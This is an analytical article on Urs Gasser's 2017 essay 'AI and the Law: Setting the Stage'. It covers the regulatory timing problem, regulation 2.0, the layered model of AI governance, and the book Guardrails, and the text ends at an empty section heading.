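# Urs Gasser's essay "AI and the Law: Setting the Stage" (2017)

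## Law and AI before the essay

"AI and the Law: Setting the Stage" is a short essay about how legal systems should respond to artificial intelligence. Urs Gasser, a Swiss legal scholar who then ran the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, published it on 26 June 2017. Little AI law existed at the time. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found a few American state laws on self-driving cars and drones, and almost no courts that had worked out who is responsible when an AI system does harm. Lawyers disagreed about whether legislators should fill that gap or wait. Gasser had previously studied cloud computing, and the essay reuses several ideas he developed in that work.

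### Gasser and his center in 2017

The Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society brings together scholars, technologists, policy experts and advocates who study digital networks. They publish research, build software tools, teach, and connect people from different fields. Gasser had been the center's executive director since 2009 and a professor of practice at Harvard Law School since 2013, according to TUM's *Prof. Dr. Urs Gasser*, his profile at the Technical University of Munich, where he works now. Before Harvard, he directed a research center for information law at the University of St. Gallen. ITU's *Urs Gasser*, a speaker biography from his Harvard years, lists cloud computing, the internet of things and AI among his subjects at the time. His work on them reflects a longer-running interest in how law and innovation affect each other.

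AI became a large part of the center's work in January 2017, when a group of donors announced the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which started with $27 million. The Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab were its founding academic institutions. According to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), $10 million came from Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, and another $10 million from Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and two smaller donors gave $1 million each.

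The donors reasoned that algorithms already influenced which news people saw, which loans they qualified for and what work they did, and that engineers and companies should not shape such systems alone. The fund would therefore bring in social scientists, philosophers, lawyers and others. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and co-founder of the center, thought that in all these cases reasoning and judgment were moving away from people. He thought this was sometimes good, because it frees people for other pursuits, and sometimes "profoundly worrisome", because big decisions lose their connection to human understanding and accountability.

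According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*, the fund first committed $7.6 million, of which $5.9 million went to the two anchor institutions. They chose to start with media and information quality, social and criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. Some questions, such as whether AI reinforces existing biases, applied to all three areas.

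None of this concerned machines that might one day match human intelligence. In February 2017, Gasser had told a reporter for The Harvard Crimson's *Get Smart* that the center was "less focused on the longer-term risks of 'Big AI'" than on systems with an important effect on people's lives right now. The reporter took "Big AI" to mean the human-like systems of science fiction. The article's present-day examples were algorithms that help courts set bail, help banks decide who gets credit, and pick the news stories in a Facebook feed. Gasser wanted to know whether judges and banks were using algorithms that treat minorities unfairly.

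Judges and banks already work under law, so a lawyer who starts with their use of AI does not need to wait for future technology. Starting there also set Gasser apart from the people whose alarm had brought AI regulation into the news. Scherer quoted Elon Musk in his introduction. Musk had suggested in 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that some regulatory oversight might be wise.

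### The timing problem

Rule-makers who act early know little about what a new technology will do, but if they wait, the technology becomes hard to change. This timing problem is also called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British historian of science. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* traces the lack of early knowledge to two causes: a young technology is still changing, and its effects only become evident once people use it widely and build social and economic life around it. That process also makes later change expensive.

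The motor car is a good example. On 20 July 1908 several British members of parliament questioned John Burns, the minister in charge of local government, about cars (Hansard, 1908). One member wanted the authorities to stop registering any car that could exceed twenty miles an hour. Another proposed fifteen, because fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed the surface of the roads. Burns declined because a royal commission had advised against mechanical speed limiters and he knew, as an engineer, that people could tamper with them. He preferred lower speed limits in particular places. Local authorities had requested sixty-nine of these, including one of two miles an hour, and he had granted most of them.

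Nobody in the exchange mentioned sedentary lives or how much land cars would occupy. ACOLA's *Locked into the car* (2018), an Australian case study, lists both among the consequences of mass car use, along with congestion, accidents and greater personal freedom. By then roads, car parks and repair shops had grown up around the car and locked it in. But in 1908 one member had already said that it was impossible to do away with motor cars entirely, and had asked for tar on all the roads to keep the dust down. So the two halves of the dilemma can overlap, since Parliament was already too late to remove the car and still too early to know what it would do. Tar would reduce the harm that members could see, but it would also improve the roads that cars would come to depend on.

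### Two answers from 2016

In *Stifling artificial intelligence*, the Turkish lawyers Gurkaynak, Yilmaz and Haksever (2016) argued for waiting and warned against what they called premature regulation. Two of them practiced at an Istanbul law firm, and the third worked for IBM Turkey, part of a company that sells AI systems. They proposed a "threshold ability test", in which scholars should look for the point at which AI could cause concrete disadvantages big enough to offset its contribution to economic efficiency and welfare. They thought that before that point, regulators could easily act too soon and do irreparable damage.

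One of their reasons was that nobody had a definition of AI robust enough to support a rule. Another was that nobody could predict how systems far more capable than people would behave, so rules against them would be guesswork. They also argued that humanity might need advanced AI to survive some natural threat, in which case holding it back could be fatal. They did accept technical, safety and health standards like those in the car industry, as long as these were essential and not merely precautionary, and they wanted rules that support research, including research on the risks of AI. They also praised a Tennessee statute that stops local governments from banning self-driving vehicles.

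Gurkaynak and colleagues did not say how anyone would recognize the threshold, and one of their own examples is a reason not to wait for it. Bacteria that double every minute fill a bottle at noon. At 11:55, with five doublings left, the bottle is only about 3% full (1/2⁵). They used the example to show how late people notice exponential change. If AI develops that way, a regulator who waits until the harm is plain will have very little time left. Gurkaynak and colleagues also tied the threshold to the moment when AI competes with the human mind, but the bail and credit algorithms that worried Gasser were already in use and nowhere near that point.

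Matthew Scherer, an American attorney, proposed a regulator for AI but acknowledged that its job would be hard. Regulating AI before any harm occurs is difficult because AI research needs little physical infrastructure, can involve people in many countries, and can combine parts that separate teams designed without coordination. Outsiders may also be unable to spot a dangerous feature. Relying on liability after harm occurs is also problematic because an autonomous system may act in ways that its makers could neither foresee nor control.

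His answer was a statute, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act, and an agency of AI specialists that could certify systems but not ban them. A developer who wanted a certificate would test the system in a closed environment, then hand over the test results and the complete source code, and the agency would run tests of its own. What the certificate changed was liability:

- If a certified system caused harm, the victim would have to prove negligence, meaning carelessness in its design, manufacture or operation.
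- If an uncertified system caused harm, its makers and sellers would be strictly liable, meaning that they would pay whether or not they had been careless. The victim could recover the full sum from any one company in the chain.

Scherer also proposed ways for the agency to correct itself. It would have to review its definition of AI periodically, and it would publish a report whenever a negligence suit over the design of a certified system succeeded, much as American investigators do after air accidents. He meant the proposal to start a conversation, and he closed by asking only that lawyers examine the benefits and drawbacks of regulation "sooner rather than later".

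The two proposals are closer than "regulate" and "don't regulate" suggest, since Scherer would let companies sell uncertified systems and his opponents would accept essential safety standards. They differ mainly on who bears the risk while little is known. Scherer put it on companies that skip certification. The threshold test leaves much of it with the public, who can recover only what existing law allows. His opponents accepted this because they feared losing innovation more.

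### The cloud paper of 2013

Gasser had already studied the timing problem in a less alarming technology, cloud computing. Cloud computing moves storage and processing from a user's own machine to large data centers, whose capacity the user rents over the internet. Gasser led a project on it at the center from 2010, and *Cloud Innovation and the Law* (Gasser, 2013) drew general lessons from the project.

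The parts of cloud computing were decades old, but running them together at great scale and renting them out was new. The result was an innovation in itself and also what Gasser called an "innovation-enabling technology", because other people could build new things on it. A job that would take one computer a thousand hours can run on a thousand computers for one hour at the same price. A young company no longer has to buy servers before it has customers. Dropbox, a file-storage service, owned no infrastructure and ran its software on Amazon's.

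Such layering makes regulation harder. Gasser thought the complexity of the cloud market made rules more likely to have unintended effects, and he pointed to the proposed Cloud Computing Act of 2012. The American bill would have created a new kind of computer-crime violation, using definitions from NIST, the federal standards institute, which had not written them for use in statutes. Legal scholars criticized the bill as imprecise.

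Gasser described two responses to a new problem. The default, which he called subsumption, is to apply old rules, and the other is to pass new statutes. Cloud companies and their customers first settled most questions by contract. Courts became involved later, for instance in an American copyright case over a video recorder that stored television programs remotely.

The later pages of the paper set out the idea of law that reappears in the essay. Lawyers had traditionally treated law in this field as a constraint that forbids something and threatens a penalty, as when copyright law imposes damages for unauthorized copying. Gasser added two other functions. Law can enable, as contract law does when it lets innovators set the ground rules of their own dealings. It can also level, by correcting an imbalance of power, as competition law does with monopolies and model contracts do for the weaker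 party. One measure can do both. For example, NIST's support for common technical standards makes it easier for different companies' systems to work together and reduces the advantage a company gets from owning a standard.

The paper lists factors for deciding when to introduce rules but gives no formula. Lawmakers have to balance room for innovators against protection for users, and Gasser advised them to consider how mature the technology, its standards and its markets are. He also advised them to keep monitoring afterwards, since changes in the technology and its use can alter the need for a rule or weaken an existing one. Lawmakers therefore have to revisit the question of timing repeatedly, whereas the threshold test is meant to identify a single right moment.

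Gasser argued that anyone who regulates a technology this new has to assume uncertainty, so regulatory systems should be designed for learning, with feedback loops and ways to assess and correct themselves. Some tools already existed, such as sunset clauses (a law lapses on a fixed date unless legislators renew it), periodic reviews and public consultations. Gasser found many of them crude or badly matched to the speed of the technology, citing the European Union's long review cycles.

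A harder problem is that regulators cannot learn much without data or a way to measure success. Gasser acknowledged that evidence on the effects of cloud computing was mostly anecdotal and that there was no agreed way to judge success. For rules on data breaches, he wrote, it was far from obvious what success would even mean. He proposed better "interfaces", meaning channels that carry research findings, competing values and the results of earlier rules to the people who write the next ones. His examples were modest, such as European efforts to turn research about the internet into material that regulators could use. He therefore makes a good case that regulators need to learn, but gives much less support for the claim that they can.

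### Geneva, June 2017

On 7 June 2017, nineteen days before the essay appeared, Gasser chaired a session at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. The record of the session, *Transformations on the Horizon* (2017), is a rough live transcript from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. It is more reliable for the gist of the discussion than for the exact wording.

Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at IBM, described the future as a partnership in which people supply good questions, common sense and value judgments while machines supply statistical reasoning. Gasser asked whether people were already handing over the questions and the judgment too, and whether they would need new critical thinking skills. Zittrain had voiced a similar worry in January. Rossi replied that people have long delegated tasks, such as long division to calculators, but were not close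 to delegating the specifically human abilities. She wanted evaluators to judge the person and the machine together, never the machine alone. That would show whether the pair makes good decisions, but perhaps not whether the person still contributes much to them.

Salil Shetty, the head of Amnesty International, said that the companies and governments that hold personal data have far more power than everyone else, and he argued that the ethics of AI should rest on human rights. Gasser asked whether AI could in turn change how people conceive of human rights, including the principles themselves, and whether it might call for new kinds of rights. Shetty agreed that human rights are not static and that the United Nations and other bodies constantly reinterpret them. But he would not compromise on the core, which for him included equality, justice and freedom from discrimination.

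Vicki Hanson, president of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals, gave an example similar to that of the motor car. She said Alexander Graham Bell invented the telephone to help his deaf wife, but it later shut deaf people out of well-paid jobs that required phone calls. Gasser asked her whether the enthusiasts at the summit should lower expectations. She thought the message could stay positive, but she did not want developers to leave out people with disabilities again.

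## What the essay argues

*AI and the Law* starts from AI that was already in use, as Gasser's remarks to The Harvard Crimson did. Gasser saw AI spreading quickly through schools, homes and hospitals. He expected it to improve well-being, safety and productivity, though he called the evidence for this anecdotal. He also saw significant risks for workers, developers, firms and governments.

A digest on the website The Living Library reduces Gasser's *AI and the Law* to nine short theses in his own words. A list like this cannot prove much. Some of the theses are predictions, others are advice, and few come with more than a sentence of reasoning. They are easier to judge against a concrete case. Suppose that a hospital buys software that examines chest scans and marks possible lung tumors for a radiologist to check. (This example is only an illustration and does not come from Gasser.)

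### Many techniques, many uses

Gasser argued that AI is a collection of methods, such as speech recognition, computer vision, machine translation and robotics, rather than a single technology. People will use these methods for a growing range of purposes, and no agreed definition covers them all. Lawmakers should therefore look at particular techniques in particular uses. For example, a hospital might use AI both to take dictation and to help radiologists read scans. A doctor can see a dictation error on the page, but if the software and the radiologist both miss a tumor, nobody sees it. A single rule for AI in hospitals would probably be too strict for dictation or too lax for scans.

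Gurkaynak and colleagues had treated the lack of a definition of AI as a reason to wait. Gasser's thesis suggests a way around the problem, since a rule about software that reads medical scans does not have to define AI. But a general AI law would need a definition. In a later book chapter, *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, Gasser found that there was still no standard definition and that the choice of terms has consequences once it enters regulation.

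Because AI has so many uses, Gasser expected legal issues to arise around infrastructures and humans as well as data and algorithms. The hospital could face all four kinds. Patients may not have agreed to let the maker train its software on their scans, and the algorithm may make errors that nobody can explain. An infrastructure problem may arise if a new scanner produces images unlike those the software was trained on. The human problem is that a tired radiologist may stop looking closely wherever the software marks nothing.

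Gasser had made a similar point about electronic health records. Gasser and Palfrey (2011) argued in *Fostering innovation and trade in the global information society* that such records need more than computers that can exchange data. Doctors, laboratories and insurers also have to coordinate their routines, the law has to protect privacy, and staff need the skills to use the system. Even a technically perfect system can fail because of cultural issues.

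Gasser then separated application-specific issues from cross-cutting ones. In the hospital, one application-specific issue is who should compensate a patient if the software misses a tumor and the radiologist relies on it. Another is how much clinical evidence the maker should have to provide before doctors use the software. Privacy and discrimination are cross-cutting because they also arise with credit and bail algorithms. The distinction helps a lawmaker decide who should write a rule. For example, medical specialists can set the standard of clinical evidence, while a general law can forbid discrimination in every field.

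In practice, even a cross-cutting rule needs specialists in each field to apply it. A general ban on discrimination, for example, does not specify what a hospital should measure. For the scanning software, the obvious measure is how often it misses tumors in different groups of patients, while for a bail algorithm it might be how often it wrongly labels people in different groups dangerous.

### Learning systems and "regulation 2.0"

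Few people develop or understand AI, but it affects a great many, who typically see it as a "black box". Gasser concluded that this information asymmetry, together with a high degree of uncertainty, requires learning systems. This thesis, the essay's most demanding for lawmakers, is much the same as the conclusion he reached about cloud computing in 2013. In the 2017 essay he named a possible starting point, "regulation 2.0", by which he meant accountability that is dynamic, works in real time and relies on data.

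The term was at least four years old. Grossman (2013), in *Peer Progress and Regulation 2.0*, a February talk at Princeton, contrasted two ways to build trust. Under "1.0" a business needs permission before it acts, while under "2.0" it acts first and answers for the results afterwards, as eBay sellers do through their ratings. Nick Grossman worked at Union Square Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in web platforms. AVC's *Data, Transparency, and Regulation*, a blog post by his colleague Fred Wilson, defines the term more plainly as letting companies operate freely if they report openly on what they do, while regulators still set rules and measure the reported data against them. Another AVC post, *Video Of The Week*, describes this as a change from "yes/no" to "yes, if", where the "if" is data.

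The fullest version is by Grossman (2015), in *Regulation, the Internet Way*. By then he was also an affiliate of Gasser's center, so the term may have reached Gasser that way. His main example was Seattle, where a city council committee voted in 2014 on rules for services such as Uber and Lyft. The proposal would have limited them to 300 cars citywide and required special permits, driving tests and vehicle inspections. Grossman imagined a different ordinance, under which companies could opt out of the existing rules if they took bookings and payments electronically, let drivers and passengers rate each other, and opened their data so that the public could audit safety and equal access. He accepted that this would mean more risk at the start, but argued that total risk would fall because regulators could see problems and correct them quickly.

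The weakness is that the regulated companies hold the data. Grossman admitted that large platforms would hesitate to share it and that many regulators lacked the technology and skills to use it. He thought companies would cooperate only if they had a real incentive to avoid traditional regulation. Regulation 2.0 therefore depends on traditional regulation. A company that can already operate without permission gains nothing by sharing its data in exchange for that freedom, and in 2017 few laws required permission for AI. Scherer's certificate did offer companies an incentive by reducing their liability.

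In Wilson's own success story, the city did not have to persuade any restaurant to share data. Restaurants in New York were illegally pouring cooking oil into the sewers. City analysts compared the locations of blocked sewers with a list of restaurants that had no contract for grease removal, and inspectors who followed up their leads were right 95% of the time. The city could do this because one of its agencies already certified that restaurants had such contracts, which is a rule of the "1.0" kind.

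Suppose the hospital may use its software without prior approval, as long as the maker reports every result to a regulator. The maker would have to record what the software marked, and the hospital would have to add what doctors later found. Either could leave out embarrassing cases. The reports would also be slow, because a missed tumor may not be discovered for months or years, whereas a passenger can rate a rude driver within minutes. And a regulator who discovers a high error rate cannot give patients back the time they lost. Grossman acknowledged that the stakes are higher in health care but still preferred accountability to permission. For this software, it seems better to require both some testing before use and reporting afterwards. Gasser's wording allows this, since he said only that such approaches "might provide interesting starting points".

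### Sectors, functions and tools

Gasser predicted that the answers to all these issues would form a complex set of norms that differ by sector and probably by country. The hospital's supplier will have to follow medical rules that don't apply to a credit-scoring company, and different medical rules abroad. Gasser later said that relaxed privacy law had helped AI companies in the United States, and warned that rules are hard to transplant from one country to another. Lawmakers should therefore be wary of copying a foreign statute whole. Gasser and Palfrey had recommended that countries instead design laws that work together, for example through common standards. Different rules make it more expensive to sell the same software in many places. They could also help regulators learn, since regulators could compare a country that requires clinical trials with one that does not, if both publish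 their results.

The next thesis brings back the constraining, enabling and leveling functions from the cloud paper. Gasser thought all three made law a powerful tool for developing AI for social good. A lawmaker could apply each of them to the scanning software:

- A constraining rule would forbid the maker to sell the software until it has tested it on scans from patients like the hospital's own.
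- An enabling rule would let the hospital try an unapproved version in a supervised trial, in which a radiologist also reads every scan independently.
- A leveling rule would make the maker tell hospitals and patients how often the software misses tumors, and in which groups of patients it does worst.

These rules resemble the premarket duties, regulatory sandboxes and disclosure duties that Gasser later listed in "Governing AI With Intelligence" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2024). The same rule can affect people differently. Compulsory disclosure puts the patient on a more equal footing but constrains the maker. The trial enables the maker and the hospital but removes a protection from the patients who take part.

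Law is also only one tool in what Gasser called the governance toolbox, and he wanted lawmakers to consider all of the tools. *Re-Coding Privacy Law*, his slides from that December (Gasser, 2017), used the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's scheme, in which law, social norms, markets and code all regulate behavior. For the scanning software, hospitals could refuse to buy a product without published trials. Radiologists could adopt a professional norm of reading each scan before they look at the software's marks. The designers could go further and hide the marks until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, which might reduce careless reliance more than a statute could.

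The people who know these tools may not talk to each other. United Nations University's *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately* uses almost the same case, an AI system that misdiagnoses a cancer. In its example, lawyers ask who is liable, technologists discuss the design and ethicists debate the morality, but the three groups seldom talk to each other. Gasser tells lawmakers to look beyond law but gives no method for choosing between the tools or deciding who should choose.

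### Can "enabling" excuse weak rules?

If a law that permits something counts as good use of law, a legislator can present almost any concession to industry as enabling, including exempting the software's maker from testing or giving it immunity from lawsuits. Gasser's later work gives reason to take this objection seriously, because he described extensive lobbying by large technology companies for guardrails that suit their businesses. Companies that want lighter rules would naturally prefer to call them enabling.

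The best reply among the essay's theses is that the law, the rule of law and human rights "remain critical bodies of norms" in a world of advanced AI. Human rights would then limit what an enabling rule may do. A legislator could let the hospital experiment, but could not let it use software that misses far more tumors in one ethnic group, or deny injured patients any remedy.

This reply only partly succeeds. Human rights do not specify an acceptable error rate, and software that is equally poor for everyone may harm many patients without discriminating against any of them. Somebody also has to enforce the rights. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, argues that international AI governance already has too many principles and declarations without binding authority, and that urgent statements gradually lose credibility when nobody enforces them. A patient also cannot complain if she does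 not know that the software performs badly for people like her. Leveling rules would help her more directly, because disclosure gives her the evidence for a complaint. So an enabling rule for the hospital is acceptable if it comes with binding disclosure and an authority that can stop the trial. Gasser's theses are compatible with these conditions but do not require them.

### Re-coding the law

Gasser's last thesis concerned AI within the legal system. He suggested that people might eventually have to re-imagine the rule of law and "re-code" the law. If an injured patient sued the hospital and the judge used AI to assess the medical evidence, both the diagnosis and the judgment would depend on systems that few people understand. The patient's right to a reasoned decision would then need protection in court as well as in the hospital.

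Gasser had used the word "recoding" before in a different sense. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Recoding Privacy Law* (2016), a summary of an article he published that December, lawmakers were used to treating technology as a threat to privacy. Recoding meant using technology to protect privacy and combining legal with technical expertise. One example Gasser later gave, in *Futuring Digital Privacy*, is secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Researchers have used it to study pay gaps. In principle, hospitals could use it to calculate the software's overall error rate without exchanging patient records. That would remove one reason for withholding data from a regulator, though a company might still want to hide bad results.

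Gasser's more ambitious thesis is that AI "might" improve law itself "in the longer run". This is much weaker than the two claims that Günther (2026) questions in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, that AI could refine legal norms until each case has a single correct answer and that it could make people comply perfectly. Gasser's thesis gives today's lawmakers little to act on. It is also in some tension with his thesis that the rule of law remains critical, because he did not specify which parts of the rule of law should stay the same.

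### A warning against two mistakes?

In his theses, Gasser describes uncertainty and calls for learning systems. Readers often infer that he is warning lawmakers against both premature rules and regulatory paralysis, but he does not state that warning explicitly.

The part of the argument about premature rules has good support. If AI is many techniques, its uses keep multiplying and few people understand it, then a detailed, permanent statute on AI in general would probably contain serious mistakes. This is a weaker argument against narrow rules or rules that legislators can easily revise.

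The half about paralysis also depends on information asymmetry. Much of the knowledge that comes with wider use goes to the companies that build and run the systems. A regulator who responds to uncertainty by watching for ten years, without any power to demand data, may know little more at the end, while hospitals will have come to depend on the software. Waiting is therefore a poor way to learn unless the law at least requires companies to report. Gasser did not spell this out in the theses, but it follows from what he wrote about who understands AI. Neither half includes a standard for how much evidence is enough to justify a particular rule.

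## From the essay to the layered model and Guardrails

In his theses, Gasser advised lawmakers to consider the whole governance toolbox, but he did not explain how its tools fit together. He took up that problem in November 2017 with Virgilio Almeida, a Brazilian computer science professor affiliated with his center. *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (Gasser and Almeida, 2017) sorted the tools into three layers between AI applications and society. In 2024 Gasser published *Guardrails* with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford. That book has a different subject: how society guides people's decisions.

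### Three structural challenges

Discussions of AI policy in 2017 often took the form of lists of issues, such as privacy, autonomous weapons and the loss of jobs. Gasser and Almeida thought lawmakers should also look at three challenges that any system of AI governance has to meet:

- Developers know far more about AI systems than consumers and policymakers do. Governance therefore has to include ways to improve everyone's understanding of AI.
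- People do not agree on what they want from AI. It has large potential benefits as well as risks, and designers often have to trade one value against another. Governance needs places where people can weigh costs and benefits and look for agreement, and it has to let countries with different values work together.
- Governments lack suitable methods. Even if everyone understood AI and shared the same goals, it would be hard to design effective and legitimate measures while so much is uncertain. Gasser and Almeida called this "government mismatches".

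Gasser and Almeida concluded that these challenges count against command-and-control regulation, in which the state issues orders and punishes disobedience. To regulate this way, a state has to know what to order and have enough public agreement to justify it. They preferred arrangements in which governments, companies and other groups share responsibility, and took the governance of the internet and nanotechnology as models.

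This argument is stronger against detailed commands than against simple ones. A legislature can forbid insurers to charge women more than men without understanding the software that sets the premiums, because an inspector can compare the prices.

### The layers and the insurance company

Engineers manage complex systems through modularity. They work out which tasks depend heavily on each other and which do not, so that they have fewer connections to analyze. Layering is a form of modularity that stacks the parts. For example, a web browser's programmers do not need to know whether its data will travel by cable or by radio, because another layer of the network handles transmission. Gasser and Almeida cited the OSI reference model, a late-1970s scheme for computer networks. They also cited David Clark, an internet researcher at MIT, who divided cyberspace into people, information, logical building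 blocks and physical foundations.

Their own model has a technical layer at the bottom, an ethical layer above it, and a social and legal layer at the top. They illustrated the ethical layer with an AI application that analyzes an insurance company's data and charges a certain group higher premiums because of variables such as gender or age. They did not extend the example to the other two layers, but it is easy to do so.

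The technical layer consists of algorithms and data. For this layer, Gasser and Almeida borrowed five principles from a computer science seminar: responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. The insurer's developers could record which variables the software uses and let auditors compare the premiums of men and women who are otherwise alike. Gasser and Almeida also wanted data rules that guard against discrimination on listed grounds, including race, religion, sex, gender and disability, but not age. A developer who followed the list could therefore leave age in the software, although their own example treats premiums based on age as unfair.

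The ethical layer contains principles that apply to every kind of AI. Gasser and Almeida named human rights and the general principles of the IEEE, an association of engineers, as sources for them. They wrote that the insurer's software would violate the principle of equal or fair treatment. Insurers could reply that if young drivers make more claims, equal premiums would make older drivers pay part of the cost of those claims. The principle does not settle whether fairness means the same price for everyone or the same price for the same risk.

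In the social and legal layer, people create institutions and decide who is responsible for what. Gasser and Almeida's example was the agency Scherer had proposed, which would have the power to define AI and certify systems. In the insurer's case, a legislature could allow premiums based on age, forbid those based on gender, and give overcharged customers a way to get their money back.

### Standards first, legislation later

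Gasser and Almeida thought people could develop these instruments at different times. In the near term, proposals could focus on standards and principles for algorithms. In the middle and long term, countries could pass legislation for mature applications. A committee of governments, companies and other groups could look after global principles while no international AI law existed.

The order is a reasonable response to the timing problem because a standard is easier to correct than a statute. But Gasser and Almeida did not define a mature application, and they added that some layers would matter only if the risks were "substantial and concrete", so their order has the same weakness as the threshold test of Gurkaynak and colleagues. Early standards can also become hard to change. If insurers spend ten years building their prices around a permissive standard, they will depend on variables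 that a legislature may later want to forbid.

Binding rules also already existed. Gasser and Almeida themselves praised the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, as a rich regional example. They credited it with a limited "right to explanation" of automated decisions, but the article they cited for this is titled "Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist".

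### What came from the essay

Gasser and Almeida cited the essay once, to support their statement that any model of AI governance has to fit within existing laws and policies, particularly human rights, because nobody develops AI in a vacuum. This is clearly the essay's thesis that human rights remain important.

The paper shares other points with the essay without citing it for them. Gasser and Almeida repeated that AI has no universally accepted definition and is a set of techniques, but they cited a 2016 report of the One Hundred Year Study on AI for this, so the point did not originate with the essay. They also repeated the point about information asymmetry, which the essay gave as a reason for learning systems and the paper made the first requirement for governance in general.

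Gasser and Almeida left some of the essay's ideas out of the paper, including regulation 2.0 and the constraining, enabling and leveling functions of law. They asked for better collective understanding but proposed no feedback loop through which a regulator would revise its rules. They added the layers and the order of the instruments. The paper therefore develops the essay's advice about the toolbox more than its advice about learning.

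### When the layers disagree

If age predicts insurance claims, using it serves the technical principle of accuracy and may be legal, but it violates Gasser and Almeida's ethical principle. They did not explain which layer should take priority.

Their point about existing law provides part of an answer, since an insurer must obey a statute that forbids such premiums. If the law permits them, though, the model offers no way to decide whether the ethical objection is strong enough to stop them. Appealing to human rights would not help much, because Gasser and Almeida treat human rights both as a source of ethical principles and as part of existing law. However, they called the model a "helpful heuristic" that shows how principles, norms and laws can work together, and did not present it as a way to settle disputes.

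Later researchers redefined the layers. In *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) accepted Gasser and Almeida's distinction but wanted a model that companies could use. They compared governance to an hourglass, with outside requirements flowing down through an organization into its AI systems. In an insurance company, for example, managers would turn a ban on gender-based premiums into company policy, and developers would build it into the software and keep monitoring the results. The researchers developed the model with industry partners and tested it with a large Finnish financial company while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal.

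Mäntymäki and colleagues also ranked outside requirements roughly by how binding they are, with law first, then ethical guidelines, then pressure from investors and the public. The insurer can use this ranking to see what it must obey, but a legislator cannot use it to judge whether the law is fair.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, complained that layered models leave open how the layers interact and how to check compliance across them. Their own framework puts law at the top, followed by standards, assessment procedures, tools and metrics, and certification. For example, a law might require insurers to treat customers fairly. A standard would specify what fair pricing means, and the lower layers would cover testing a particular system and certifying it.

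In such a framework, the lower layers carry out the law, so the law prevails over them. This makes the framework less useful where there is no law to carry out. Agarwal and Nene applied it to AI incident reporting and found that most jurisdictions did not legally require such reporting. Gasser and Almeida, by contrast, had proposed standards and principles for the years before legislation.

The most recent alternative comes from *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026), published in Lawfare, a website on law and security. Sabbah and Uziel are AI officials at Israel's National Digital Agency but wrote in a personal capacity. They adapted a scheme that the legal scholar Yochai Benkler devised for the internet in 2000. Their infrastructure layer contains chips and data centers, their logical layer contains models and software, and their social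 layer contains the ways people and institutions use AI. They noted in one sentence that Gasser includes an ethical layer. They considered his model valuable but thought that three simpler layers better match how AI companies and other actors work.

This is less of a rejection than it seems, because Gasser and Almeida sorted the means of governing AI, while Sabbah and Uziel sorted the technology and its uses to see which international bodies deal with each part. An insurer's software would fall into their social layer, but that would not show whether its prices are fair.

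Sabbah and Uziel observed that a rule about fair outcomes, which belongs to the social layer, may force developers to change a model's training data in the logical layer. The insurer's developers might delete gender from their data and find that the software still infers it from a customer's occupation. Lawyers and developers would then have to work on the problem together. This observation counts against both models. The layers of a computer network save effort because people can mostly work on one without thinking about the others, but layers of AI governance seem to offer much less of that advantage.

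### Guardrails for human decisions

Many people use the word "guardrails" for limits on AI systems, such as rules that make a chatbot less likely to produce offensive text. Joanna Bryson, who reviewed the book for *Science*, had expected it to be at least partly about these limits. In *Guardrails*, a blog post about her review, Bryson (2024) explained that the book is not about them.

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger use the word "guardrails" for the ways society influences a person's choices. Some guardrails affect the information people have, as food labels do. Others are norms for choosing between options, or rules about how far a choice binds the person who made it. The book's guardrails leave the final decision to the individual, much as a guardrail on a road marks the edge but doesn't stop a determined person from climbing over it.

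The Berkman Klein Center's launch announcement for *Guardrails* gives the book's main argument. Efforts to govern digital technology focused first on networks and later on data. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger think they should now focus on decisions, because the real promise of AI is better decisions, and this tempts people to let machines decide. They argue that society needs social innovation more than technical innovation.

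*Guardrails* proposes four design principles. Boye's summary of a talk by Mayer-Schönberger describes three of them. The guardrails should empower individuals by helping them decide better instead of deciding for them. They should be socially anchored, so that they grow out of public debate, and they should encourage learning by both the decision-maker and everyone else. The fourth principle is apparently self-restraint, which according to Fuxreiter's *Book review* (2024) means that guardrails should not overreach and that technical tools should not replace social institutions such as law.

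Mayer-Schönberger's example was a chip that stops a car from exceeding the speed limit. He objected to it because it takes the decision away from the driver. The principles can conflict here, because a chip that a town had debated and voted for would be socially anchored but would still not empower the driver. Pedestrians might reasonably care more about the vote than about the driver's freedom to decide.

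### The collision over Überlingen

*Guardrails* opens with an air accident. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a freight plane were approaching each other at the same altitude near the border between Germany and Switzerland. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Their plane's automatic warning system then signalled them to climb, while the freighter's signalled its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, and the planes collided above the German city of Überlingen, killing everyone on board both planes.

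Pilots today must follow the warning system even when a controller contradicts it. But in *Guardrails*, a review for family doctors, Berkey (2024) reports that Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger consider it deeply flawed to accept AI's decisions blindly. They think the important question is which kinds of decision a guardrail, technical or social, makes possible.

The accident is an awkward case for them, because the machine's instruction was right. It supports the narrower point that people have to settle in advance which instruction prevails. The pilots' training had not made this clear, and a rule for pilots has since filled that gap. The layered model lacks this kind of rule.

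Their mortgage example is better evidence against blind trust. Berkey recounts a study of approval algorithms, which found that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than White applicants with similar finances. Developers train such algorithms on past decisions, including biased ones, and the bias can grow if they later train them on the algorithms' own decisions. A loan officer who always followed the algorithm's recommendation would help preserve that bias.

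### What the reviewers thought

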